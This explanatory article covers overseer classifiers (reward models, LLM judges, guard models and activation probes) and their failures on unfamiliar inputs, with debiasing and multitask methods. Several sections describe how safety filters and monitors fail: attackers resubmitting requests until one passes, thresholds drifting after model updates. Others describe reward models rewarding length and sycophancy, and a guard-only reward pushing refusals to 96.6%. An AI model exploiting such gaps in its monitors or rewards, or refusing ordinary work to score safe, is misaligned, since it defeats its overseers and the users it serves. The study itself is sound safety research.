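# Do Classifiers That Judge AI Outputs Work on Inputs They Were Not Trained On?

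## What are overseer classifiers, and what counts as an unfamiliar input?

An overseer classifier is a learned model that scores or labels an AI system's outputs or internal states. Developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) rely on such classifiers because people can read only a small fraction of the text these systems write. Some overseer classifiers supply the score that a model is trained to increase. Others block dangerous requests and answers, or select conversations for closer review. Developers build each classifier from a finite set of labelled examples, then run it on material that differs from those examples: new topics, longer documents, text from newer models, and sometimes text chosen to fool the classifier. Whether its judgements stay correct on these unfamiliar inputs has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on how the inputs differ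 from the training examples.

### One response, four classifiers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot gives a long, polite and confident reply saying that ibuprofen is fine at normal doses. This is wrong, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding.

A *reward model* takes in the question and the response and puts out a single number. Developers usually make one by attaching a small layer to a language model, which turns the model's final internal state into a score. They then fit it to comparisons in which somebody picked the better of two responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

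$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r$ is the score, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and if $y_1$ scores two points higher, the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The constant could even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3.1 for the ibuprofen reply therefore means little without the score of another reply to the same question.

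An *LLM judge* gives its verdict in text. Most commonly, it receives a question $Q$ and two responses, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and returns a verdict $\hat V$ with an optional explanation $C$. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) represents this as a mapping from $(Q, R_1, R_2)$ to $(C, \hat V)$. Given the ibuprofen reply and a shorter reply that warns about bleeding, the judge should choose the shorter one. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model to do this, while others fine-tune one on past verdicts.

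A *guard model* labels a prompt, a response or an agent's action under a safety policy. In a typical setup, from *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), the model's prompt contains a list of unsafe categories and the conversation, and the model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and the violated categories on the next. The guard model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. Qwen3Guard's categories range from violence to copyright but don't include bad medical advice, so "safe" is probably the right label for the ibuprofen reply under that policy. A developer who wanted a different result could use the models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which take a written policy as input on each run. Older safety classifiers aren't given the policy and have to learn it from labelled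 examples, so they can learn shortcuts instead (features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the label is meant to track).

An *activation probe* does not work on the text. As a language model processes a passage, each of its layers turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds them up and squashes the sum into a probability:

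$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

where $a_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, $w$ the weights and $b$ an offset. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start from this form to catch harmful answers while the model is still writing them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, include a version that averages over all tokens, and they raise a flag when the result exceeds a threshold. Probes are cheap because the monitored model has computed the activations anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the saving over LLM monitors at about a millionfold. Their probes target exchanges that could lead to serious real-world harm, and they give medical advice as an example. Such a probe should score the ibuprofen exchange high, and it should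 do the same if the reply were correct, because the label tracks the stakes and not the accuracy.

So a low reward, a lost comparison, a "safe" label and a high-stakes flag could all be correct for the same six paragraphs.

### What an error costs

When a classifier provides the *training signal*, the model in training writes responses, the classifier scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training can therefore spread a scoring error across many responses. If the classifier gives longer responses higher scores, for example, the model learns to write longer ones. Even a classifier that labels correctly can produce bad behaviour if its label covers only part of what the developer wants. The Qwen Team trained a small model with its guard model as the only reward, 1 for a safe response and 0 otherwise, and the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of the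 test prompts were harmful, so many refusals were appropriate. But when the team added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the trained model refused only 5.3% of the time, and an independent guard model still rated 98.1% of its responses safe (an LLM judge rated 86.5% safe). Because refusals are safe and the first reward did not measure helpfulness, the refusal rate could rise this much without the guard model mislabelling anything.

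A *filter* blocks requests or answers as they come in. Its false alarms block people who did nothing wrong, who account for nearly all the traffic, while its misses let dangerous answers through. Anthropic's earlier filter refused 0.38% of production traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues give as one reason it was hard to deploy. Their replacement flagged 0.05%. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, weighted both kinds of error when they chose their threshold. They gave a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary requests, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false alarm rate on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

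A *monitor* passes suspicious cases on for a second look, so a false alarm uses only computing time or a reviewer's attention. It can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a classifier that acts on users directly. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of other cases, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best LLM they compared it with caught 55%. They consider both too weak to act on users directly. The same probe catches far more as a first stage, where false alarms on 20 to 40% of harmless cases are acceptable. Cunningham and colleagues use a light classifier as a first stage inside a filter. In one version, this classifier sends roughly a tenth of traffic to a stronger classifier and refuses nothing itself.

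### Four ways to measure errors

*Accuracy* is the share of a classifier's labels that are correct. For a judge that compares two responses, it is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better one, and random guessing scores 50%. Accuracy is misleading when the classifier is meant to detect something rare. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a program that labels every conversation "safe" is 99.9% accurate.

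Work on filters and monitors therefore relies on the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, together with the share of harmful items it catches. Both depend on the threshold. *AUROC*, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a lower value means the ranking is systematically reversed. *Calibration* is how well scores work as probabilities. Among all items that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, about 80% are positive. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave AUROC unchanged. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes ranked cases well but were imperfectly calibrated, so the researchers sent the cases nearest the median score for further review, instead of those nearest 0.5.

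A filter can stop working as intended while its AUROC stays nearly the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the probe and threshold, and then replaced the underlying language model with an updated release. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. The update raised the scores of harmless prompts but changed the ranking of prompts little, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. Such a shift directly harms a filter with a fixed threshold, but a uniform shift would not affect a reward model that ranks answers to one prompt.

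### Questions can change without responses, and the reverse

"Unfamiliar" can mean several things. Singh and colleagues separate two of them by treating a judge's input as a draw from a distribution of questions $\mathcal{Q}$ and a distribution of responses $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R}$$

The question distribution covers subject matter and difficulty. The response distribution covers style, competence and the quirks of whichever model family did the writing. (Strictly, a response depends on its question, so the product is a simplification, but a useful one.)

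The questions can become unfamiliar to a judge while the style of the answers stays familiar, or the reverse. Suppose developers trained a judge on medical questions with answers from last year's chatbot. If the company releases a new chatbot and users keep asking about warfarin, only the answers are unfamiliar, and their mistakes may be rarer and harder to spot. If the company instead keeps the old chatbot and lets it answer questions about tenancy law, the subject is new but the prose style is familiar. Singh and colleagues tested both situations. In one test they replaced older, weaker generators with newer, stronger ones, and in the other they kept the generators and used questions absent from training. Nearly all their judges lost accuracy under each change.

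Activation probes add a complication that this split does not cover. A probe takes a model's activations as input, so updating the model can change the probe's input even when the prompts stay the same, as they did in Shire and Kim's experiment.

### Four tests, and what each one samples

An *in-distribution test* uses new examples from the same source as the training data. It estimates how the classifier will do on similar inputs, and it catches memorisation. It reveals little about shortcuts, because whatever made a shortcut work on the training examples is also present in the new ones. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites a medical case in which neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new X-rays from the original one.

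*Held-out transfer* measures performance on whole datasets or tasks that the developers kept out of training. It covers only collections that somebody has already gathered and labelled. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and kept near-maximum-length ones for the test, partly because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The probe that averages over tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, a gap that an in-distribution test would not have shown. However, thousands of examples from six datasets are still only six draws from the population of possible datasets, and those six may have been collected and labelled in similar ways.

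A *probing shift* is a test set in which the intended rule and a suspected shortcut give different answers. The tester constructs these cases rather than sampling from what users are likely to send. For instance, if she suspects that a reward model favors longer answers, she might pair short correct medical answers with long wrong ones. The Qwen Team builds training pairs on the same principle, matching "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the shared wording doesn't predict the label. Kramár and colleagues' legitimate security questions are a similar test, because a probe that relies on hacking vocabulary will flag them. This method only tests for shortcuts that someone already suspects.

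*Adversarial selection* chooses examples using the classifier's own scores. A developer may generate a hundred responses and keep the top-scoring one, or train a model against the score. An attacker may keep rewriting a request until it passes. Because these procedures search for high scores, they find the classifier's errors far more often than chance would. Suppose a filter wrongly passes one harmful request in a thousand. Testing on a random sample would give an error rate of about 0.1%, but an attacker with a thousand independent tries has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Plaut therefore separates adversarial distribution shift from the natural kind. The measures also differ, and Cunningham and colleagues report serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts and hours until discovery rather than accuracy. A dataset of attacks is not enough to test adversarial selection. Kramár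 and colleagues' red-team set, as they describe it, was made by having another model rewrite each attack once, with no feedback from the probe's score, so in that respect it is closer to another held-out dataset.

These four get harder in the sense that each departs further from ordinary sampling, but a classifier that handles a harder one may still fail on an easier one. For example, a reward model could ignore length perfectly in a probing test and still fail on legal questions.

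### What people can check, and what has to carry over

Alignment researchers distinguish between components whose relevant behaviour people can check directly and components they must trust to generalize from the cases they checked. For example, a system might predict how a particular person would answer a question after a few minutes' thought. Testers won't check every prediction, but they can check any of them by asking the person, and they can focus a limited number of checks on questions where two candidate predictors disagree. If the same system predicts what the person would conclude after ten weeks of reflection, and no check has run longer than two weeks, the only reason to trust the prediction is that the short cases resemble the long ones. Trust is even harder to justify when nothing people can check resembles the behaviour that matters.

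The ibuprofen reply is checkable because a pharmacist can grade it in a minute. A developer worried about medical conversations can therefore have a sample graded and measure the classifier's error rate on those inputs. This is not possible when a reward model scores a proof or code that no available reviewer can follow. Outputs of future models and attacks nobody has devised yet are an intermediate case. People will be able to grade them eventually, but a filter has to act when they arrive, whereas a monitor that stores records lets people correct its mistakes later. Using another AI system to do the checking does not remove the difficulty because, as Plaut points out, that system can also misgeneralise.

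## How does a classifier come to rely on a shortcut in its training data?

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, and a pharmacist has picked the better answer in each pair. In 950 pairs the better answer is also the longer one, because careful answers tend to mention more risks. In the other 50, the longer answer is worse because it contains padding or mistakes. These 50 are the *minority examples*, the few training examples in which the shortcut, here choosing the longer answer, gives the wrong result. The developer wants the model to learn what the pharmacist knows, but a model that only counted words would match the pharmacist's choice in 95% of the pairs.

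### Why training rewards any feature that predicts the label

Training minimises the average *loss*. For one pair, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the pharmacist's choice. A model with no information gives every pair a $p$ of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693. Now let the model give the longer answer a bonus of $d$ points and ignore everything else. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its average loss is

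$$L(d) = -0.95\,\ln \sigma(d) - 0.05\,\ln \sigma(-d)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.199, when $\sigma(d) = 0.95$, which means a bonus of about 2.94 points. Counting words has removed 71% of the loss. The loss depends only on the scores and the recorded choices, so a feature that predicts those choices lowers it by the same amount whether the feature makes an answer better or only tends to accompany better answers.

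Learning the shortcut also weakens the push to learn other features. During training, each pair pushes on the model in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the better answer. Suppose medical accuracy favours the better answer by one point in all 1,000 pairs. At the start, the pairs push its weight up with a total strength of 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Once the length bonus has reached its best value, the 950 pairs in which the better answer is longer contribute 0.05 each and the other 50 contribute 0.95 each, for a total of 95. The push towards medical accuracy has therefore fallen by about four-fifths before the model has learned anything about it. Length is probably also much easier to extract from a text than medical accuracy, and if so, the model will learn it first.

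The minority examples still affect training, since they make up three-quarters of the remaining loss. With enough training, a large model may get them right, but it can do that by memorising 50 answers instead of learning why they are better. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) makes the general point that when a heuristic usually gives correct outputs, the loss does little to push the model towards the rule that covers harder cases.

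An in-distribution test has the same 95-to-5 split as the training data, so it can't reveal which rule the model learned. Here is how the length rule compares with a model that judges content and errs on one pair in twenty, whichever answer is longer:

| Rule | Similar test set (longer is better in 950 of 1,000) | Balanced test set (500 of 1,000) | Reversed test set (50 of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
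| Pick the longer answer | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Judge the content | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If the content judge were instead wrong on one pair in ten, the length rule would score higher on the similar test set, and a developer who chose between them by score would choose the wrong model.

Real reward models show a milder version of this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, took responses with separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the correct preference as a fixed mixture of the two (one quarter and three quarters). They then varied how strongly the two ratings were correlated in the training set. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on test pairs similar to the training data fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On test pairs in which the two ratings tended to conflict, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The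 conflicting pairs are probably harder in themselves, since accuracy on them was lower even at zero correlation. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem doesn't require an artificially extreme training set.

### Two well-documented shortcuts in language data

The clearest evidence comes from two older tasks with much simpler labels than "better answer". In the first, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI, the standard training set, has 393,000 such pairs written by crowdworkers. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) gives a representative example: "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" entails "The doctor mentioned the manager". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, and in MNLI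 this usually means entailment. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support this word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can handle them with a second shortcut about negation and still rely on word overlap for other pairs.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to expose the rule. They generated its 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. In every pair the second sentence reuses words from the first, but only half the pairs are entailments. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", for example. They trained four models on MNLI. One was BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large body of text. All four scored well on MNLI's own test set and were nearly perfect on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives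 the right answer. On the pairs where it gives the wrong answer, they mostly scored under 10%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

BERT can probably represent who did what to whom, because it does well on grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the training data did too little to make BERT use this ability. A larger model may not help. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which RoBERTa and the far larger GPT-3, both fine-tuned on MNLI, scored similarly on HANS.

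The second task is to decide whether two questions are paraphrases, meaning that they ask the same thing. QQP, a collection of about 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora, includes the paraphrases "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?". Only about 1,000 of its pairs have the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests this task with pairs made by swapping words within real sentences, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Five people judged each pair. BERT scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs from the same source. A program that always answered "paraphrase" would have done about as well on those PAWS pairs, because about 31% of them are paraphrases.

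When Zhang and colleagues added 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's PAWS accuracy rose to 85% and its QQP accuracy didn't fall. A simpler model that ignores word order learned nothing from the same pairs. So the remedy requires a model that can represent the intended rule and enough examples in which the shortcut fails. Writing those examples also requires knowing what the shortcut is, although Tu and colleagues found that joint training on several general datasets can help without that knowledge.

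Tu and colleagues also tracked the minority examples during training. They counted 727 in MNLI and 247 in QQP, under 0.2% of each dataset. BERT's accuracy on ordinary test data levelled off after about three passes through the training set, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on MNLI's minority examples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Developers commonly stop training when accuracy on ordinary test data stops improving, so they stop while the model is still learning the minority examples.

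### Length, formatting, confidence and stock phrases

Preference data have the same structure as the medical example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are overrepresented among those annotators chose, so a reward model can learn to use length as a sign of quality. It can learn to use formatting, such as headings and bullet points, in the same way.

RM-Bench tests reward models for reliance on shortcuts, as HANS and PAWS do for the older tasks. On its Easy split the correct response has the more elaborate style, and on its Hard split the wrong response does. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists results for twelve publicly available reward models. All twelve scored between 80% and 91% on the Easy split, but nine scored below 50% on the Hard split. One of the nine, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 88.6% on Easy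 and 34.9% on Hard, so it preferred the more elaborate wrong response on about two-thirds of the Hard comparisons. *SteerRM* (2026) takes the near-random Hard scores as a sign that many reward models rely on style more than on meaning.

RM-Bench varies several aspects of style together, whereas *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates single features. It compares two versions of a response that differ in one feature and checks whether reward models and people prefer the same version. Miscalibration, its measure of how far the models' preferences depart from people's, exceeds 50% for vague wording and for jargon but is only about 15% for structured formatting. People like structured answers too, so a reward model that favours them is partly right. In the same tests, LLM judges' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

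Confident wording and agreement with the user have been measured less precisely, but both turn up repeatedly. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates reward models on a benchmark with separate subsets for assertiveness, appeals to authority and sycophancy, among others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, though four recent ones did much better than an older one.

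Stock phrases can also predict labels. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that predict a dataset's labels, and applies it to RewardBench 2, another benchmark for reward models. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00 and an odds ratio of 161. A teacherly opening line was predictive in the mathematics subset, as were headings in the factuality subset. These results describe the benchmark's data, not any reward model's behaviour, but they mean that a reward model could get part of its score by detecting apologies.

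Whether a shortcut such as length raises or lowers a score depends on the dataset. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, found that reward models trained on mathematics gave longer solutions markedly lower scores. A developer who assumed that reward models give long answers higher scores would have corrected the bias in the wrong direction.

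### Training against the shortcut

Balancing the training data so that longer answers are preferred half the time can remove useful information, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports earlier work in which balancing lengths reduced the correlation between reward and length but also lowered overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts for which annotators preferred the longer response. More recent methods try to reduce a model's dependence on length without discarding the cases where length matters.

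*DynaCF* tests the model's dependence on surface features while it trains. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, make edited copies, or counterfactuals, of each preferred response. Fixed rules strip the formatting, cut repetition or tone down confident phrases, and are meant to leave the content alone. The current reward model then scores the original and the copies. If $m$ is the original's lead over the rejected response and $m_k$ is the lead of copy $k$, the pair gets a sensitivity score $s$ and a weight $w$:

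$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(|m - m_k| + \mu\,F_k\Big), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

$K$ is the number of copies, $F_k$ is 1 if copy $k$ scores below the rejected response and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ sets the penalty when this happens. Suppose the preferred answer to a medical question scores 2.0 points above the rejected one, and its only copy, which has no headings, scores 1.4 points above it. The sensitivity is 0.6, so this pair counts for 0.4 of a normal pair in the next training step. The weighting shifts influence away from the pairs whose preference is most easily explained by presentation and toward the others.

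With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split from 41.3% to 50.0%, and with an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.8% to 54.4%. Easy accuracy hardly changed. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model still did no better than chance on the Hard split. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, below that of the ordinary method. At that point the model has not yet come to rely on anything, so the scores identify the wrong pairs. The shortcuts also have to be named in advance, because somebody must write a rule for removing each one. The rules cover length, formatting, verbosity and tone.

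Ye and colleagues measure the suspected shortcuts instead of editing them out. Their method, PRISM, counts characters and vocabulary diversity with simple programs, and asks GPT-4o to rate each response for qualities such as sycophancy. It changes the loss for a pair to

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K_{\text{inv}}\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

where $\Delta r$ is the preferred response's lead. The term $K_{\text{inv}}$ is close to 1 when the two responses match on the measured features and close to 0 when they differ widely. Matched pairs therefore need a larger lead to reach the same loss, and in those pairs the shortcut can't supply it. The last term penalises any correlation $\rho_j$ between the rewards and feature $j$ across a batch of responses. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two additions.

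PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training on a model of the same size and 87.0% for the best competing method. Its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet it scored only 46.9% on RM-Bench's Hard split, lower than several of the models it beat overall. Removing the correlation with the measured features evidently did not make the model judge content correctly when style favored the worse response. The choice of features may be part of the problem, because the ratings from GPT-4o included helpfulness, which a reward model is normally supposed to track. PRISM, too, works only on shortcuts that someone has listed.

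*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes a way to reduce a reward model's reliance on shortcuts without retraining it. The method finds the neurons whose activity correlates with a predefined attribute and suppresses them when the model is in use. The paper reports that altering fewer than 2% of the neurons made the models less sensitive to several surface features, with no loss elsewhere.

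Listing every shortcut is hard, and correcting only some may increase a classifier's reliance on others. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting length alone can increase reliance on features that accompany length, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. Automated search can find more shortcuts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 response pairs, tested the explanations with edited responses, and identified six specific biases. Fine-tuning on examples that target such biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general accuracy.

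Yang and colleagues try to do without a list. Their method, CausalRM, splits a language model's numerical representation of a prompt and response into two parts. It computes the reward from only the first part, which they call causal, and a penalty limits how much information that part can carry. An auxiliary classifier is trained to predict the preference from the second, "non-causal" part, while training adjusts the split to make that classifier fail. A decoder also has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that training can't make the task easier by discarding information.

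To test this, the researchers planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it to each response independently, then when only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time, almost the same ratio as in the medical example. In the test data, they added the phrase equally often to both. An ordinary reward model scored 11.4 points lower than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7 points and scored 70.6%. CausalRM also did better than the ordinary model without any planted phrase, for example scoring 62.3% against 59.7% on unfamiliar dialogue datasets.

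The split may not explain this result. By definition, a shortcut predicts preferences in the training data, so the auxiliary classifier should remove it from the non-causal part, and training should lead the reward to use it in the causal part. The information penalty may explain more of the result, since InfoRM, an earlier method with such a penalty but no split, lost only 4.0 points in the same test. But limiting information need not favour the intended feature, because recording whether a fixed phrase is present takes less information than recording the quality of an answer.

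In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) show that the features reflecting real preferences can in theory be identified from the data, even without a proxy measurement of the shortcut. This result depends on their assumptions about how text is generated, and it does not establish how much data a developer would need.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when the necessary examples are missing. They used a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and each group wrote its own kind of prompt, so the type of prompt was a shortcut for what the annotator wanted. They trained three reward models, one of which had an auxiliary classifier similar to CausalRM's. They then tested the models on helpfulness judgements of the harmlessness group's prompts and harmlessness judgements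 of the helpfulness group's prompts. When prompt type and objective matched perfectly in training, all three models scored just below 55%. All three improved as the researchers added mismatched examples, and the model with the auxiliary classifier had its clearest advantage when the match was strong but not perfect.

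## Why does training on several tasks sometimes weaken a shortcut?

Examples that contradict a shortcut, like those Kobalczyk and van der Schaar added, can be expensive to collect, but labelled data for other tasks often exists already. *Multitask learning* trains one model on several datasets or tasks at once, with most parameters shared, and in some experiments it reduced the model's reliance on a shortcut. It isn't obvious why this should work, since answers about tenancy law contain no information about warfarin, and the longer answer may usually be the better one there too.

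### One encoder, several output layers

Suppose the developer with 1,000 medical pairs also has preference pairs for legal questions and a collection of answers rated for factual accuracy. In the usual design, all the datasets use the same *encoder*, the large network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called its representation. Each dataset also has a small output layer of its own, which turns the representation into a score or label. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses, which *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) writes in essentially this form:

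$$\min_{\theta_s,\,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T}\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i\, L_i(\theta_s, \theta_i)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that loss, $\theta_s$ is the encoder's parameters, and $\theta_i$ is the parameters of output layer $i$. Training on a legal pair updates the encoder and the legal output layer but not the medical output layer, so the legal data can affect medical scores only by changing the encoder.

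### Why sharing an encoder can save examples

The classic argument for multitask learning concerns the number of labelled examples that each task needs. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, splits this number into two parts. Let $a$ be the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and let $b$ measure the complexity of the possible sets of features. With $T$ related tasks, Baxter's upper bound on the examples needed per task grows as

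$$a + \frac{b}{T}$$

Each task needs its own $a$ examples, because only medical labels show how the medical output layer should weigh the features. But all the tasks use the same features, so the $b$ examples needed to find them can be divided among the tasks. If we ignore constant factors and set $a$ to 100 and $b$ to 10,000, a single task needs 10,100 examples, ten tasks need 1,100 each, and a hundred tasks need 200 each.

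Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, express the same idea as a bound on error. They write the predictor for task $t$ as $f_t(h(x))$, where $h$ is the shared encoder and $f_t$ the output layer. They then ask how much worse the learned predictors are, averaged over tasks, than the best ones of this form. With $n$ examples for each of $T$ tasks, the bound typically looks like this, and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

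$$\frac{c_h}{\sqrt{nT}} + \frac{c_f}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{nT}}$$

The first term is the error from learning the encoder, and it shrinks as tasks are added, even if each task has few examples. The second is the error from learning the output layers, which adding tasks does not reduce. The third is usually small.

The bound changes if a developer keeps the encoder and trains only a new output layer for a new task. The first term is then of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, so adding datasets reduces it but adding examples to the old datasets does not. On this analysis, another 100,000 medical pairs would do little to help the encoder work on unfamiliar tasks.

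Both arguments need the tasks to be related. Baxter assumes that the training tasks and all later ones come from one "environment", a fixed source of tasks for which the same features are useful. His example is recognising handwritten characters, where removing small rotations from an image helps with every character. Maurer and colleagues' bound for the training tasks holds even if the tasks have nothing in common, but it compares the learned encoder with the best shared encoder, which may be poor for every task if the tasks are unrelated. An overseer classifier's training datasets are rarely a random sample, because developers use what they can find, and nobody can check whether later tasks will come from the same environment.

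The theory also gives little guidance on how many tasks are needed. Maurer and colleagues work out a simple case in which inputs have $d$ dimensions and every task depends on the same $K$-dimensional subspace. With very many tasks, their bound is $\sqrt{K/d}$ times the usual bound for learning each task separately, or a tenth of it if $K$ is 10 and $d$ is 1,000. If $d$ is close to $K$, they say, multitask learning isn't worth the extra computation. But they consider the guarantee safe when the number of tasks is much larger than $K^2d$, which is 100,000 for $K = 10$ and $d = 1,000$. Fewer tasks may be enough in practice, since this is a worst-case bound, but the theorem can't explain a benefit from three or four datasets.

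Both arguments are about the average error on new examples *from the same sources as the training data*, and neither covers shortcuts. On those examples, picking the longer medical answer can work as well as judging the content.

### Tu and colleagues' experiment

Tu and colleagues suggested in 2020 that needing fewer examples matters most for the minority examples. A model could hardly learn how word order affects meaning from QQP's 247 minority pairs alone. But if the encoder has already learned to represent word order and grammar from other datasets, those pairs might be enough for the model to learn that these features matter for paraphrase too. In Baxter's terms, the minority examples then have to supply only $a$, while the other datasets supply most of $b$.

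They tested multitask learning on two target tasks, entailment (MNLI) and paraphrase (QQP). For entailment, they added QQP, 60,000 PAWS pairs and SNLI, an older entailment dataset with 549,000 pairs. For paraphrase, they added MNLI, SNLI and the 30,000 HANS pairs. They tested the entailment models on HANS and the paraphrase models on PAWS, so no model trained on the challenge set used to test it. All losses had a weight of 1, and other weights made no significant difference. The accuracies below are averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. PAWS-QQP consists of altered Quora questions, and PAWS-Wiki consists of altered Wikipedia sentences.

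| Model | Training data | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Target only | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| BERT-base | Several datasets | 83.7% | 68.2% | 91.3% | 45.9% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | Target only | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | Several datasets | 86.4% | 72.8% | 91.7% | 51.7% | 57.7% |

On PAWS-QQP, both models gained more than nine points, several times the variation between runs. The HANS results are weaker. BERT-base gained 5.7 points to reach 62.5%, but the paper gives the standard deviation of that score as 3.4 in one place and 0.2 in another. If 3.4 is right, the gain is a little over three standard errors, which is suggestive but less significant than the paper reports. RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, didn't gain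 on HANS, and neither did its larger version (77.1% before, 75.7% after). Tu and colleagues think RoBERTa's pretraining may already have been enough for it to learn from MNLI's minority examples. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets changed by at most one point.

Even the improved PAWS scores are low. On PAWS-QQP, always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, far above either multitask model. If BERT-base labels all the true paraphrases correctly, then multitask training raised its accuracy on the other pairs, where the shortcut fails, from about 7% to about 22%, so it still follows the shortcut on most of them.

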